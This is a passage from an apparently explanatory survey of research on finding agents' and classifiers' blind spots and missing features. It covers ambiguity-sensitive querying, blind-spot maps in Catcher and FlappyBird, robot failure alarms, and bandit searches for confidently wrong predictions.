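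Irrelevant features also vary widely, and asking about all of them would waste people's time. ASQ therefore uses a language model's prior knowledge to judge which features matter. In the experiments with irrelevant objects, GPT-5.2 received a description of the task and judged each feature in turn. Its instructions were to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and to reject unclear cases. This removes distractions such as the distance to an apple, but it could also remove a feature that matters to only one user, and the robot would then never ask about it.

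Once the robot has chosen the most probable set, it tells the person something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests a few more demonstrations that focus on that feature. It then learns one set of reward weights from all the demonstrations. It assumes that the person paid little attention to the neglected features and close attention to the others in the original demonstrations, and the reverse in the new ones. Without these assumptions, if the person followed the request and stopped attending to the cup's angle, the robot would take this as evidence that the angle was unimportant.

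### Testing Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying

In simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup over a cluttered table. Four features mattered: distance to the laptop, height above the table, distance to a person, and how upright the cup was. A simulated teacher gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five that addressed whatever the robot asked about. The researchers scored each method by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest.

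Whichever single feature the teacher had neglected, ASQ outperformed methods that asked about random features and came close to a version that was told the right answer. It also had an advantage, of varying size, for all six pairs of neglected features. Neglecting height above the table did little harm to begin with, because paths that were good on the other three features also happened to be good on height. With four irrelevant objects and the language-model filter added, ASQ still matched or beat the random methods in every case.

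These tests favor the detector because the simulated teachers follow the same model of behavior used to build the reference distributions. Real people's attention may also shift during a demonstration, but ASQ treats it as either present or absent throughout.

The user study tested the question instead of the detector. Twelve people heard all four goals and then taught a Franka robot arm to carry a mug under three conditions. The robot gave no guidance, showed them its current best path, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The feature it named was always the right one. Each person did two tasks under each condition and gave three demonstrations per task, for a total of 216 demonstrations.

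The researchers combined each person's demonstrations with a fixed initial set and measured the change in normalized reward. It rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its path. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), though small on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most of the gain came from the weighting. When the researchers gave the demonstrations from the naming condition equal weights, the reward fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When they applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only when the robot has named the feature, because otherwise there is no way to know what the person was attending to. After watching the robot's path, participants often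 misidentified the neglected feature.

Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload. Five people preferred hearing the feature's name, five preferred seeing the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance. Some who liked seeing the path said it gave them something concrete to fix.

People also interpreted the wording differently. When the robot was uncertain about "distance to the laptop", some people demonstrated a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. The standard deviation of laptop distance across participants rose from 0.062 with no guidance to 0.137. Because attention made people differ more, the link between attention and low variance may not hold when a robot pools demonstrations from several teachers.

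*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker et al.) keeps the variance test but has the person choose between trajectories instead of giving more demonstrations, since someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature may struggle again. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero.

### Telling the causes apart

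ASQ calculates variances only for features on a list it already has, so it cannot find a feature outside that list. A missing feature may also lead it to ask the wrong question. If a user demonstrates how to stay away from their body and the robot has no feature for that, distance to the laptop may vary widely as a side effect. The robot could then ask about the laptop, and a cooperative user would answer without mentioning distance to their body.

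The two methods cover different failures and would work best together:

| Cause | What the robot observes | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | β is low for every θ | β stays low as more varied inputs arrive |
| Noise | β is low for single inputs | One θ stands out as inputs accumulate |
| Neglect | A known feature varies widely, though β may be high | The feature matters once the person attends to it |
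| Indifference | A known feature varies widely, though β may be high | The person says it doesn't matter, or it has no consistent effect even when they attend to it |

Asking the person directly whether a feature matters is often the easiest way to tell neglect from indifference. Merker and colleagues suggest this as a future extension. Participants in their user study knew from the start that all four features mattered, so the study didn't test whether the method can detect indifference.

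### Wrong labels, weak learners and missing features

Similar problems arise for a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort things into categories. *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (Meek, 2016) proves that every mistake a classifier makes involves at least one of four kinds of error. The proof assumes that each example has one correct label, which the teacher is trying to convey.

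To diagnose a mistake on a new example, the teacher adds that example to the training data with its correct label and retrains the program. If the program now gets it right, Meek calls the mistake a *boundary error*, meaning the program had too few examples to place the boundary correctly. If the program still gets it wrong, some training labels may be wrong (a *mislabeling error*), the program may have failed to choose a rule that it can represent and that fits all the examples (a *learner error*), or it may be unable to represent any such rule (a *representation error*).

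A representation error can occur even when no feature is missing. Suppose an alarm should sound when exactly one of two switches is on. The switch positions contain all the necessary information, but no weighted sum of them with a single cutoff gives the right answer in all four cases, so the program needs a more flexible rule rather than another sensor.

Learner errors are the easiest to rule out. Meek shows that some methods always find a rule that fits the training data if they can represent one. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a weighted sum, is one of these methods if it is used without *regularization*, a penalty that favors small weights. But regularization often improves predictions on new data, so a teacher may prefer to keep it and check whether weakening the penalty removes the mistake.

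No automatic test can distinguish wrong labels from missing features in general. For example, two road scenes might have identical features, but one is labeled "drive on" and the other "pull over". Either someone mislabeled a scene or the features leave out something, such as an ambulance. The program has the same data either way, but a person who looks at the scenes can usually tell which happened.

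Meek therefore proposes showing the teacher an *invalidation set*, the smallest set of labeled examples that the program cannot fit. If the program is a weighted sum of n features, this set has at most n + 2 examples. For a car with three features, lane position, speed and the gap ahead, the teacher has to inspect at most five scenes, however large the training set is. The teacher checks the labels of these scenes and corrects any mistakes. If every label is correct, the teacher adds a feature and retrains the program.

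The procedure depends on the teacher recognizing a wrong label, and Meek notes that people sometimes can't, for instance because they are unclear about the category themselves. The procedure also works less well with very flexible programs. A *nearest-neighbor* classifier gives each new example the label of the most similar one in its training data. It fails to fit that data only when two examples have identical features but different labels, which rarely happens when the features are precise measurements such as distances. It can therefore memorize every label while missing an important feature, and the teacher keeps seeing apparent boundary errors no matter how many examples they add.

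## Mapping the states where the agent is likely to err

Once we know that a feature is missing, we still need to find the states where its absence will cause mistakes. A car that can't recognize ambulances still drives acceptably on most roads, but its owner would like to know when it should hand over control. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a limited number of labels to teach the agent where it is likely to err. The result is a *blind-spot map*, which assigns each state, as the agent represents it, a probability of being a blind spot.

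To define a blind spot exactly, write x for what the agent sees, so that x = φ(s), and π(x) for the action it then takes. The oracle's judgments form a function A(s, a), which is 0 if action a is acceptable in the real state s and 1 if it isn't. Then x is a blind spot if

φ(s) = x and A(s, π(x)) = 1 for at least one real state s

Aliased states don't form a blind spot if the agent's action is acceptable in all of them, as with the red and white houses. In *A Relative Ignorability Framework for Decision-Relevant Observability* (2025), an agent on a two-by-two grid couldn't observe a "mode". Its average return was 9.79 when the mode didn't affect the best action and 7.06 when it did.

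A single bad case makes a state a blind spot, however rare that case is. A stretch of road is a blind spot whether an ambulance appears in half of the scenes that look like it or in one in a million. Knowing that a state is a blind spot is therefore not enough to decide whether asking for help is worthwhile. That also depends on how often the bad case occurs and how much damage it does.

### What a label settles

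The oracle judges a real state s, but the agent can only record the judgment under x, its representation of s. If a person approves five times when the car drives on and objects once because of an ambulance, the car records five "acceptable" labels and one "unacceptable" label for what looks like one state. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this *state-representation noise*. A single "unacceptable" label proves that x is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels rules that out, because the bad case may not have come up yet.

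Suppose the bad case makes up a share p of the real situations behind x, and the oracle judges situations drawn at random. The chance of getting n acceptable labels in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of exposing the bad case, n must be large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

| Share of situations that are bad | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

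Clearing each state takes roughly 3/p labels, or about 3,000 for the car that meets an ambulance in one scene in a thousand. No realistic query budget covers that for a whole map, so the agent has to pool evidence from many states.

A second kind of noise arises when the oracle demonstrates the task instead of judging the agent's actions. The agent compares its own choice with the oracle's and records any difference as "unacceptable". But braking and changing lanes may both be acceptable, so this *action-mismatch noise* falsely flags safe states. A match is more reliable because it shows that the agent's action was acceptable in that real state.

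### From labels to a map

The agent first combines the labels for each state it has visited, using an algorithm that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for merging unreliable labels. It doesn't need to know the right answer for any state. It starts by treating the average label of each state as the probability that the state is a blind spot. From these probabilities it estimates the overall share of blind spots, α, and the rates at which blind spots and safe states receive "unacceptable" labels, u_b and u_s. It then recalculates the probability for each state. For a state with k unacceptable labels out of n,

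P(blind spot) ∝ α · u_b^k · (1 − u_b)^(n−k)

P(safe) ∝ (1 − α) · u_s^k · (1 − u_s)^(n−k)

The two steps alternate until the estimates stop changing. If they settle at α = 0.1, u_b = 0.5 and u_s = 0.1, a state with four mismatches out of ten has a 67% chance of being a blind spot, although a majority vote would label it safe. When the oracle judges the agent's own actions, safe states never receive an "unacceptable" label, so the researchers fix u_s at 0, and a single "unacceptable" label then raises the probability of a blind spot to 1.

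Pooling makes the algorithm overconfident that a state is safe when its bad case is rare, because it assumes the same rate u_b for every blind spot. With α = 0.1, u_b = 0.2 and u_s = 0, ten acceptable labels lower the probability that a state is a blind spot from 10% to 1.2%. If the bad case there would occur only 1% of the time, the probability should fall only to 9.1%.

To extend the estimates to states that nobody has labeled, the researchers train a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote, to predict blind spots from the features the agent has. States with more certain labels count for more in training. Because blind spots are rare, a forest could score well by predicting that every state is safe, so the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples in the training data until they are as numerous as the safe ones.

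This *oversampling* inflates the forest's estimates, and the last step corrects for it. The researchers hold back 30% of the data and choose a threshold so that the share of held-back states the forest flags matches the Dawid-Skene algorithm's estimate. When the agent later reaches a state that the forest scores above the threshold, it asks the oracle what to do. An error in α therefore changes how often the agent asks, even if the forest ranks the states correctly.

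### Tests in Catcher and FlappyBird

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two simple video games, using a modified version of each to represent the real world. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit and knows only the positions of the paddle and the fruit. In the modified game, some fruits on the right-hand side are bad. The agent earns more by moving away from a bad fruit and loses 100 points for being directly beneath it, but it has no feature for the type of fruit. In FlappyBird, the agent flies a bird between pipes and learns to stay high on the approach. The modified game has copper pipes, where the agent must stay low and loses 100 points for flying high, but it can't distinguish copper from steel.

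The researchers simulated the oracle by training a second agent that could observe every feature, then using its estimates of long-term reward to judge the first agent's actions. A strict oracle accepted only the best action, while a lenient one flagged just the worst 5% of possible mistakes in Catcher and the worst 30% in FlappyBird.

They compared five ways of collecting labels. In two, the oracle looked at randomly chosen states and either judged the agent's action or showed its own. In the third, the agent played while the oracle interrupted and corrected it. In the fourth, the oracle demonstrated the game and the agent noted mismatches. The fifth added a review in which the oracle judged every mismatch, which removed the action-mismatch noise.

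The table gives scores in Catcher for states absent from the labeled data. The F1 score combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the map flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Feedback | F1, lenient oracle | F1, strict oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, action judged | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Random states, oracle's action shown | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Corrections | 0.52 | 0.46 |
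| Demonstrations | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Random states gave by far the best maps, but people don't normally give feedback that way, and nobody could safely put a car into random traffic situations. With the strict oracle, the realistic methods scored about half as well. With the lenient oracle, corrections were clearly better than demonstrations.

Demonstrations did badly because a good player avoids the states the agent needs to learn about. The expert in Catcher moves away from bad fruit, so its demonstrations contain almost no states with a bad fruit close overhead. The agent can't tell good fruit from bad, so it will go straight to those states. More demonstrations from the same expert mostly repeat the same safe states. Corrections follow the agent's own path, and a lenient oracle lets the agent come fairly close to danger before interrupting. A strict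 oracle redirects the agent at the first deviation, so strict corrections cover much the same states as demonstrations.

Reviewing the mismatches made the map worse, even though it made the labels more accurate. The lenient oracle judged most of the mismatches acceptable, leaving few examples of blind spots to learn from.

A map is useful only if it improves what the agent does. In FlappyBird, the researchers let the agent play the modified game and ask for the best action whenever it reached a flagged state:

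| Agent | Reward, lenient oracle | Steps on which it asked | Reward, strict oracle | Steps on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.66 | 100% | 12.69 | 100% |
| Never asks | −316.17 | 0% | −318.77 | 0% |
| Map from corrections | −125.44 | 14% | −147.21 | 21% |
| Map from demonstrations | −186.46 | 23% | −197.84 | 20% |
| Map from reviewed demonstrations | −373.46 | 5% | −151.15 | 25% |

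With the lenient oracle, the map from corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while the agent asked on 14% of steps. The map from unreviewed demonstrations closed 39% of the gap. Its false alarms helped, because they made the agent ask early and the oracle then steered it away from danger.

With reviewed demonstrations, the agent did worse than if it had never asked. The review marked the opening states as safe, so the agent flew high without asking and reached states that no demonstration covered.

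### Imperfect experts and missing labels

The first experiments assumed that the oracle demonstrated perfect play and that the agent had fully mastered the simulator. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, relaxed both assumptions. Their less-than-perfect expert chose at random among the acceptable actions, and their undertrained agent stopped learning early. These are the results in Catcher with 50,000 labels from demonstrations:

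| Expert | Agent | F1, unseen states | Reward | Steps on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Fully trained | 0.26 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Acceptable | Fully trained | 0.40 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Undertrained | 0.33 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Acceptable | Undertrained | 0.30 | 17.7 | 9% |

For the fully trained agent, the varied expert produced a better map than the optimal expert but a much lower reward. The optimal expert never disagrees with the agent on the left-hand side of Catcher, where all the fruit is good, but sometimes disagrees in safe states on the right. The Dawid-Skene algorithm therefore separated states with no disagreements from states with some, and labeled many safe states as blind spots. With the varied expert, disagreements occurred everywhere but were more common in blind spots, and the algorithm's accuracy rose from 48% to 93%.

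The forest also ranked states far better, as the chance that it scored a random blind spot above a random safe state rose from 0.6 to 0.96. But the algorithm now underestimated the share of blind spots, so it set the threshold too high and the agent didn't ask often enough. The agent earned more reward when the researchers took a third of the labels from the optimal expert to estimate that share, and the rest from the varied expert to locate the blind spots.

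In the table, relaxing the two assumptions cut the agent's requests by more than two-thirds but also cut the reward by more than half. These results are less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion that relaxing the assumptions helped the models.

Corrections also leave the most dangerous states unlabeled, because the oracle intervenes before the agent reaches them. An agent that starts a round near one of these states therefore doesn't ask for help. The 2020 paper uses the corrections to estimate how one state leads to the next, then spreads each "unacceptable" label to the states the agent would probably have reached a few steps later. In Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the agent run into danger without correction. The method can also mark safe states as blind spots, which leads to unnecessary requests for help.

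Corrections also help fill the gaps in demonstrations. Adding them to a fixed set of 250 demonstration labels in Catcher, or 1,000 in FlappyBird, raised the agent's reward. But every label came from a simulated oracle. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect real people to correct an agent late because of their reaction times, so the agent might attribute the correction to the wrong action. They also note that in a continuous or high-dimensional representation, the agent may almost never see exactly the same x twice. The method would then have few repeated labels to combine unless it first grouped similar states.

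### When the human has blind spots too

A person who takes over from an agent isn't always the safer driver. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) consider a car trained in a simulator without ambulances and a human who is uncomfortable near trucks. The car's inputs include features for ambulances, but its policy ignores them because they never mattered in training.

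To find features that matter to the human, the method fits a model that predicts the human's actions from all the available features, then removes any feature that adds nothing to what the agent already uses. If the human and the agent disagree while one of the remaining features is active, such as "ambulance one lane to the left", the method labels the state as an agent blind spot. If they disagree while none is active, it treats the disagreement as a human mistake. To find human blind spots, it predicts what the human would do in the simulator and checks whether that action is much worse according to the agent's own reward estimates.

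Two random forests then predict the probability of a blind spot for the agent and for the human, and whichever has the lower probability takes control. In Catcher and a driving game with a three-lane highway, where another trained program stood in for the human, this did almost as well as a hand-off policy that had learned directly from rewards in the target world.

Selecting the features was essential. In the driving game, trees were green in the simulator and red in the target world. When the researchers skipped the selection step, the method associated red trees with agent blind spots and gave the human control all the time. A detector that flags anything unfamiliar would tend to make the same mistake.

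The method doesn't handle states that are blind spots for both. Its rule always puts one of them in control, even if both are likely to fail, so a real car would need a third option, such as slowing down or stopping.

*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) studied blind spots in real people. Participants studied a menu and then prepared 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. They made errors on about 24% of their actions. Confusing salt and sugar accounted for 7 percentage points, and the other 17 came from causes such as forgetting an ingredient.

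The researchers' model tries every combination of up to three ingredients that a person might be unable to identify, with different rates of random error, and calculates how probable the person's actions would be in each case. It identified the exact combination about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% by guessing. With the rate of random error fixed at 1%, the model did very poorly because it attributed every random error to another ingredient the person couldn't identify.

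Knowing the cause of an error matters because a person who can't tell salt from sugar needs labels on the jars, while a forgetful person needs reminders. But this approach requires an observer who already knows every relevant feature and the right action in each state. The observer can use it to identify which of those features someone lacks, but not to discover a feature that the observer lacks too.

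### When known features don't predict the danger

A blind-spot map depends on blind spots correlating with features the agent's representation includes. The experiments were designed to meet this condition. In Catcher, bad fruit falls only on the right-hand side, and the agent's representation includes the fruit's position.

If bad fruit could fall anywhere, the map might still be accurate, since the definition counts every state in which treating a bad fruit as good would be unacceptable. But the agent would have to ask about fruit all over the screen, whereas it can ask selectively when bad fruit is correlated with location.

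Suppose a car encounters 100,000 road scenes, 100 of which contain an ambulance. If the car registers the size and color of vehicles, and all the ambulances are among the 2,000 scenes with a large white vehicle, it can cover every ambulance by asking in those 2,000 scenes, though only one request in 20 is necessary. If it registers nothing that correlates with ambulances, 2,000 requests will cover two of them on average, and it would have to ask in every scene to be sure of covering all 100.

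Most real cases probably lie in between. The 2019 paper gives the example of a noisy feature that predicts 30% of ambulances. The car can hand over control when it meets those, but it will confidently drive past the other 70%. A correlation can also fail in a new place. For example, a map that relies on ambulances being white won't help in a city where they are yellow.

The assumption matters less in states that people have labeled, where a single objection is proof regardless of the other features. Experts' behavior can also reveal a problem without any comparison to the agent. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from cases where experts act differently in the same recorded state, which may mean that they saw something the record omits. The method gives each trajectory a hidden variable for the missing information and estimates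 how much that variable would need to explain. If it would need to explain very little, the record is safer to learn from.

When known features don't predict the danger, the remaining options are to act cautiously everywhere or to add the missing variable to the agent's model.

### Failure alarms for current robots

Modern robots often run on *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models have no short list of features to build a map from, so researchers use their internal vectors. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that takes these vectors as input while the robot works and outputs a score for how likely the attempt is to fail. It is trained on whole attempts, each labeled only as a success or a failure, which takes much less work than labeling individual states.

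The researchers set the alarm threshold with *conformal prediction*, which uses the scores of past successful attempts to limit false alarms to a chosen rate. The guarantee holds only if new attempts are statistically similar to the old ones, and it doesn't limit the number of failures the alarm misses.

In simulation, on tasks absent from the training data, failed attempts received a higher failure score than successful ones 78% of the time on average, compared with 74% for the best alternative method and 50% for guessing. The failure signal therefore partly carries over to new tasks. For the real-robot tests, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. Those 390 failures are harmless when a robot is handling household objects, but collecting failures this way on a public road would be unsafe.

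These alarms often respond to a failure that has already begun, such as an object slipping from the gripper, so they can help even when nothing predicted the mistake, as long as there is still time to stop. Like the map, they can't detect a hazard if the network's vectors are the same with and without it. The score stays the same until the consequences become visible.

The coverage problem remains. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built an alarm from internal features with names such as "bowl grasped", so it can also describe what went wrong. In simulation, it separated failures from successes almost perfectly for one model. On a physical robot, the main version of the alarm was not reliably better than chance. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which prevented damage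 but also kept the agent from collecting more failure data, as corrections do in Catcher. As a result, only 9 to 14% of the frames in those attempts showed a failure, compared with about 65% in one of the simulated tests.

The best version of the alarm caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove and raised one false alarm. In a task of stacking two cups inside a third, it caught every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first. Attempts that failed on the first cup ended before the robot reached any state the alarm had learned to recognize.

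### Learning when to ask

Even with a good estimate of the risk, an agent must decide whether help is worth the lost reward and when to take back control. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for these decisions. An agent first masters a set of training tasks without access to an expert. It then faces unfamiliar tasks, where it can hand control to an expert at any step but receives a reward penalty for doing so. The penalty ranges from zero to roughly the average reward per step, at which level an agent that always asks for help gains nothing.

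It is hard to choose a rule for when the agent should ask an expert for help without having seen the new tasks or the expert. Danesh and colleagues simulate this problem by training a weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks and using the original agent as the expert. They keep the rule that works best in the simulation.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, training more than 2,600 policies, all with simulated experts. No method was consistently the best, and all fell well short of a near-optimal policy that had trained on the test tasks with the expert present. The researchers attribute this gap to the simplicity of the rules the methods could choose from, and say that better practice tests would not have closed it.

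## Searching for a classifier's confident errors

Ramakrishnan and colleagues mapped blind spots for agents that act over many steps, but classifiers can have them too. A classifier usually gives each input a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. People tend to check the labels with low scores and trust the rest, so they are most likely to miss errors on *unknown unknowns*, inputs that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence.

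The standard way to spend a labeling budget is *uncertainty sampling*, which has people label the inputs the classifier is least confident about. It finds mistakes near the boundary between categories but reaches the confident ones last. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on photos of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Color separates these animals perfectly, so the classifier may learn to use only color and label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. The confidence score comes from the same rule as the label, so if the rule ignores nose shape, a dog's nose can't lower the classifier's confidence that a white animal is a cat.

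Random checks would find such errors only slowly. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considers a company that screens web pages for hate speech so that ads don't appear next to it. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier correctly classifies 95% of both hateful and harmless pages. A reviewer would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one piece of hate speech that the classifier missed, along with about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

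### Paying people to find errors

Attenberg and colleagues instead recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look for web pages that the classifier would mislabel. Workers earned 1 cent for every five pages they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, decided each page's correct label.

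In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours for a judgment and couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers then showed workers the classifier's label immediately. Workers responded by submitting harmless pages the classifier had flagged, since these were easier to find than the hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted the label was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each kind of error and paid more for mistakes the classifier made with more confidence.

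The researchers compared this with a common quality check, which draws equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages workers submitted and 9% of those in the quality check. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The classifier had been 100% confident in about a quarter of the errors workers found, but close to undecided in most of those the quality check found. These percentages somewhat overstate the workers' advantage, because workers could look at many pages and submit only the promising ones.

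The errors also had something in common. When the researchers trained a new classifier only on pages that workers had found, it did fairly well on other pages from the same collection, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. But it did poorly on the errors from the quality check.

### Dividing up the search

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the search, so people only have to label the inputs an algorithm selects. The algorithm needs the classifier's labels and confidence scores but not its inner workings or training data. A designer chooses a *critical class*, a label that is harmful to assign wrongly. The algorithm then searches the N inputs to which the classifier assigned this label with confidence above a threshold (0.65 in the experiments).

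Each query to the oracle has a *utility*:

u(x) = 1 − γ · cost(x) if x is an unknown unknown, and −γ · cost(x) if it isn't

The cost of a label lies between 0 and 1, and γ sets its weight, which was 0.2 in the experiments. Every photo had a cost of 1, so finding an error was worth 0.8 and checking a correct label was worth −0.2. For text, the cost rose with the number of words the oracle had to read. The aim is to get the highest total utility from a fixed number of queries.

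An answer about one input is more useful if it also indicates which other inputs are likely to be wrong. The method therefore begins with *descriptive space partitioning*, which groups inputs that have similar features and similar confidence scores. A readable pattern defines each group, for example "white fur and no whiskers". A standard data-mining algorithm lists the patterns that occur often, and each pattern q receives a weight:

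g(q) = λ₁ · (spread of features within the group) − λ₂ · (distance from other groups' features) + λ₃ · (spread of confidence within the group) − λ₄ · (distance from other groups' confidence) + λ₅ · (length of the pattern)

The λs set the importance of each part. The task is to choose patterns that together cover every input with the lowest total weight. This is the *weighted set cover* problem, which is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast algorithm that always solves it exactly. The researchers use a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the pattern covering the most new inputs per unit of weight. If all weights are positive, its total weight is at most about ln N times the lowest possible, or roughly seven times for 1,000 inputs. An input that fits several chosen patterns goes to the group with the nearest center.

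The next decision is which group to query. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines whose payouts are unknown. The algorithm queries one input from each group. After that, it always draws a random input from the group with the highest score:

score = discounted average utility + √(2 ln(n_all) / n_group)

Here n_group is the sum of the discounts on the group's past results, and n_all is the same sum over all groups. The square root is a bonus for groups with little evidence.

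The discounts are needed because the search removes inputs from a group as it goes, so an early result may no longer describe what is left. Each past result therefore counts in proportion to

inputs left in the group now / inputs left just after that result

Standard discounting shrinks all old results at a fixed rate, even for groups that haven't changed, and someone has to choose the rate.

As an example, suppose a classifier has confidently labeled 106 photos "cat", and the partition puts them in three groups:

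| Group | Photos | Results so far | Discounted average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White chihuahuas | 6 | error, error, correct, correct | 0.15 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| White cats | 60 | correct, correct | −0.20 | 1.46 | 1.26 |
| Brown dogs | 40 | error, error, correct, error | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.60 |

Two chihuahua photos remain, compared with five just after the first result, so that result has a weight of 2/5. The later results have weights of 2/4, 2/3 and 1. The weighting lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.15 because the errors came early. (A real group of chihuahuas would contain only errors, but groups are often mixed.) The weights for the brown dogs are all above 0.9 because that group has barely shrunk. The algorithm queries a brown dog next.

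### Results on four datasets

The researchers tested the method on four datasets. One had 10,000 sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative, and another had 10,000 sentences labeled subjective or objective. For both, they biased the training data by removing certain kinds of sentences. The third had Amazon reviews, with electronics for training and books for testing. The last had 25,000 photos of cats and dogs, and in the training half all of the dogs were black and none of the cats were. The oracle labeled 20% of the search space in each test.

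Grouping helps only if the errors are concentrated in a few groups. The researchers measured this with *entropy*, which is low when most errors fall in a few groups and highest when they are spread evenly. The entropy was 32 to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. For example, errors spread evenly over eight groups have an entropy of 3 bits, and a 35% reduction would make them about as concentrated as errors spread evenly over four groups.

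On all four datasets, the full method came closer to the best possible total utility than random sampling or uncertainty sampling did. It also beat two methods that pick the inputs least similar to the training data, even though those methods need access to that data. The new discount was the best bandit strategy on three datasets, but a fixed rate did slightly better on the Amazon reviews.

With the photos, the bandit queried a group of white cats, which the training data had included, fewer times than groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs. It queried the chihuahuas often at first and stopped when none were left.

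### Unused features and absent ones

The method assumes that the available features can distinguish errors from correct predictions, but that biased training data kept the classifier from using them. In the white dog example, the features include nose shape and whiskers, but the classifier relies on color. The search is therefore better at finding features that a classifier has but doesn't use than features it lacks. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that if no available feature characterizes the errors, no learning algorithm can do better than a blind search.

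However, *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) notes that the search can use different features from the classifier. If a car's only features are lane position, speed and the gap ahead, a search that groups scenes by their camera images might put the ambulances together, and labeling a few of those scenes would then expose the missing feature.

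### Which errors are worth finding

A search that earns the same reward for every error may keep finding the same kind. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, examined the first five errors that the best bandit strategy would find in a set of cat and dog photos. Most were tabby cats near a cage. They object that the bandit's utility gives no extra credit for discovering a new kind of error, learning how far a known blind spot extends, or finding errors in regions with many inputs.

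Their alternative rewards a set of discovered errors S for how well it covers the inputs the classifier is likely to meet:

U = Σ c(x) · (similarity of x to the most similar error in S)

The sum runs over all inputs x in the search space, c(x) is the classifier's confidence, and U is zero until the search finds an error. Suppose there are two groups of ten inputs, all with a confidence of about 1, and the similarity is 0.9 within a group and 0.1 between groups. The first error found adds 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 10 to U. A second error from the same group adds almost nothing, but one from the other group adds 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8. The bandit's utility would count two errors in either case.

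Bansal and Weld use a greedy search that picks the input with the highest product of two quantities, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong and the coverage it would add. They estimate the probability from the classifier's confidence, then update it for each cluster of inputs as labels arrive. On the same four tasks that Lakkaraju and colleagues used, this search achieved 24 to 46% more coverage than the bandit on average, which is unsurprising because the bandit was designed for a different objective. It reached 48 to 74% of the coverage of a greedy search given the locations of all the errors in advance.

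Maurer and Bennette criticize both methods for counting errors that people should expect. If a classifier's confidence scores are accurate, 35% of its predictions at a confidence of 0.65 will be wrong, and finding those errors reveals nothing new. They also found that uncertainty sampling, starting just above the threshold, achieved more coverage than Bansal and Weld's search on all four datasets, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had reported. Maurer and Bennette used 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs from each dataset, so their result is less likely to be due to chance.

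They propose looking for *overconfidence*, meaning more errors than the confidence scores predict. If 20 inputs each have a confidence of 0.9, we expect two errors, so finding six gives a *standardized discovery ratio* of 3. Their search gives larger rewards for errors made with higher confidence and subtracts a penalty when many inputs are far from any discovered error. On the photos, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit. On the two sets of film sentences, where overconfidence was greatest just above the threshold, all the methods did about equally well.

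People can also help decide where to search. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes learning readable rules that approximate how a classifier makes its confident predictions, then challenging crowd workers with them.

### Finding groups of errors

If people have already labeled a test set, finding individual errors is easy, and the hard part is working out what the errors have in common. For example, classifiers that look for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to rely on the drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss patients who don't have one yet. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to motivate a method for finding groups of similar examples that a classifier often gets wrong.

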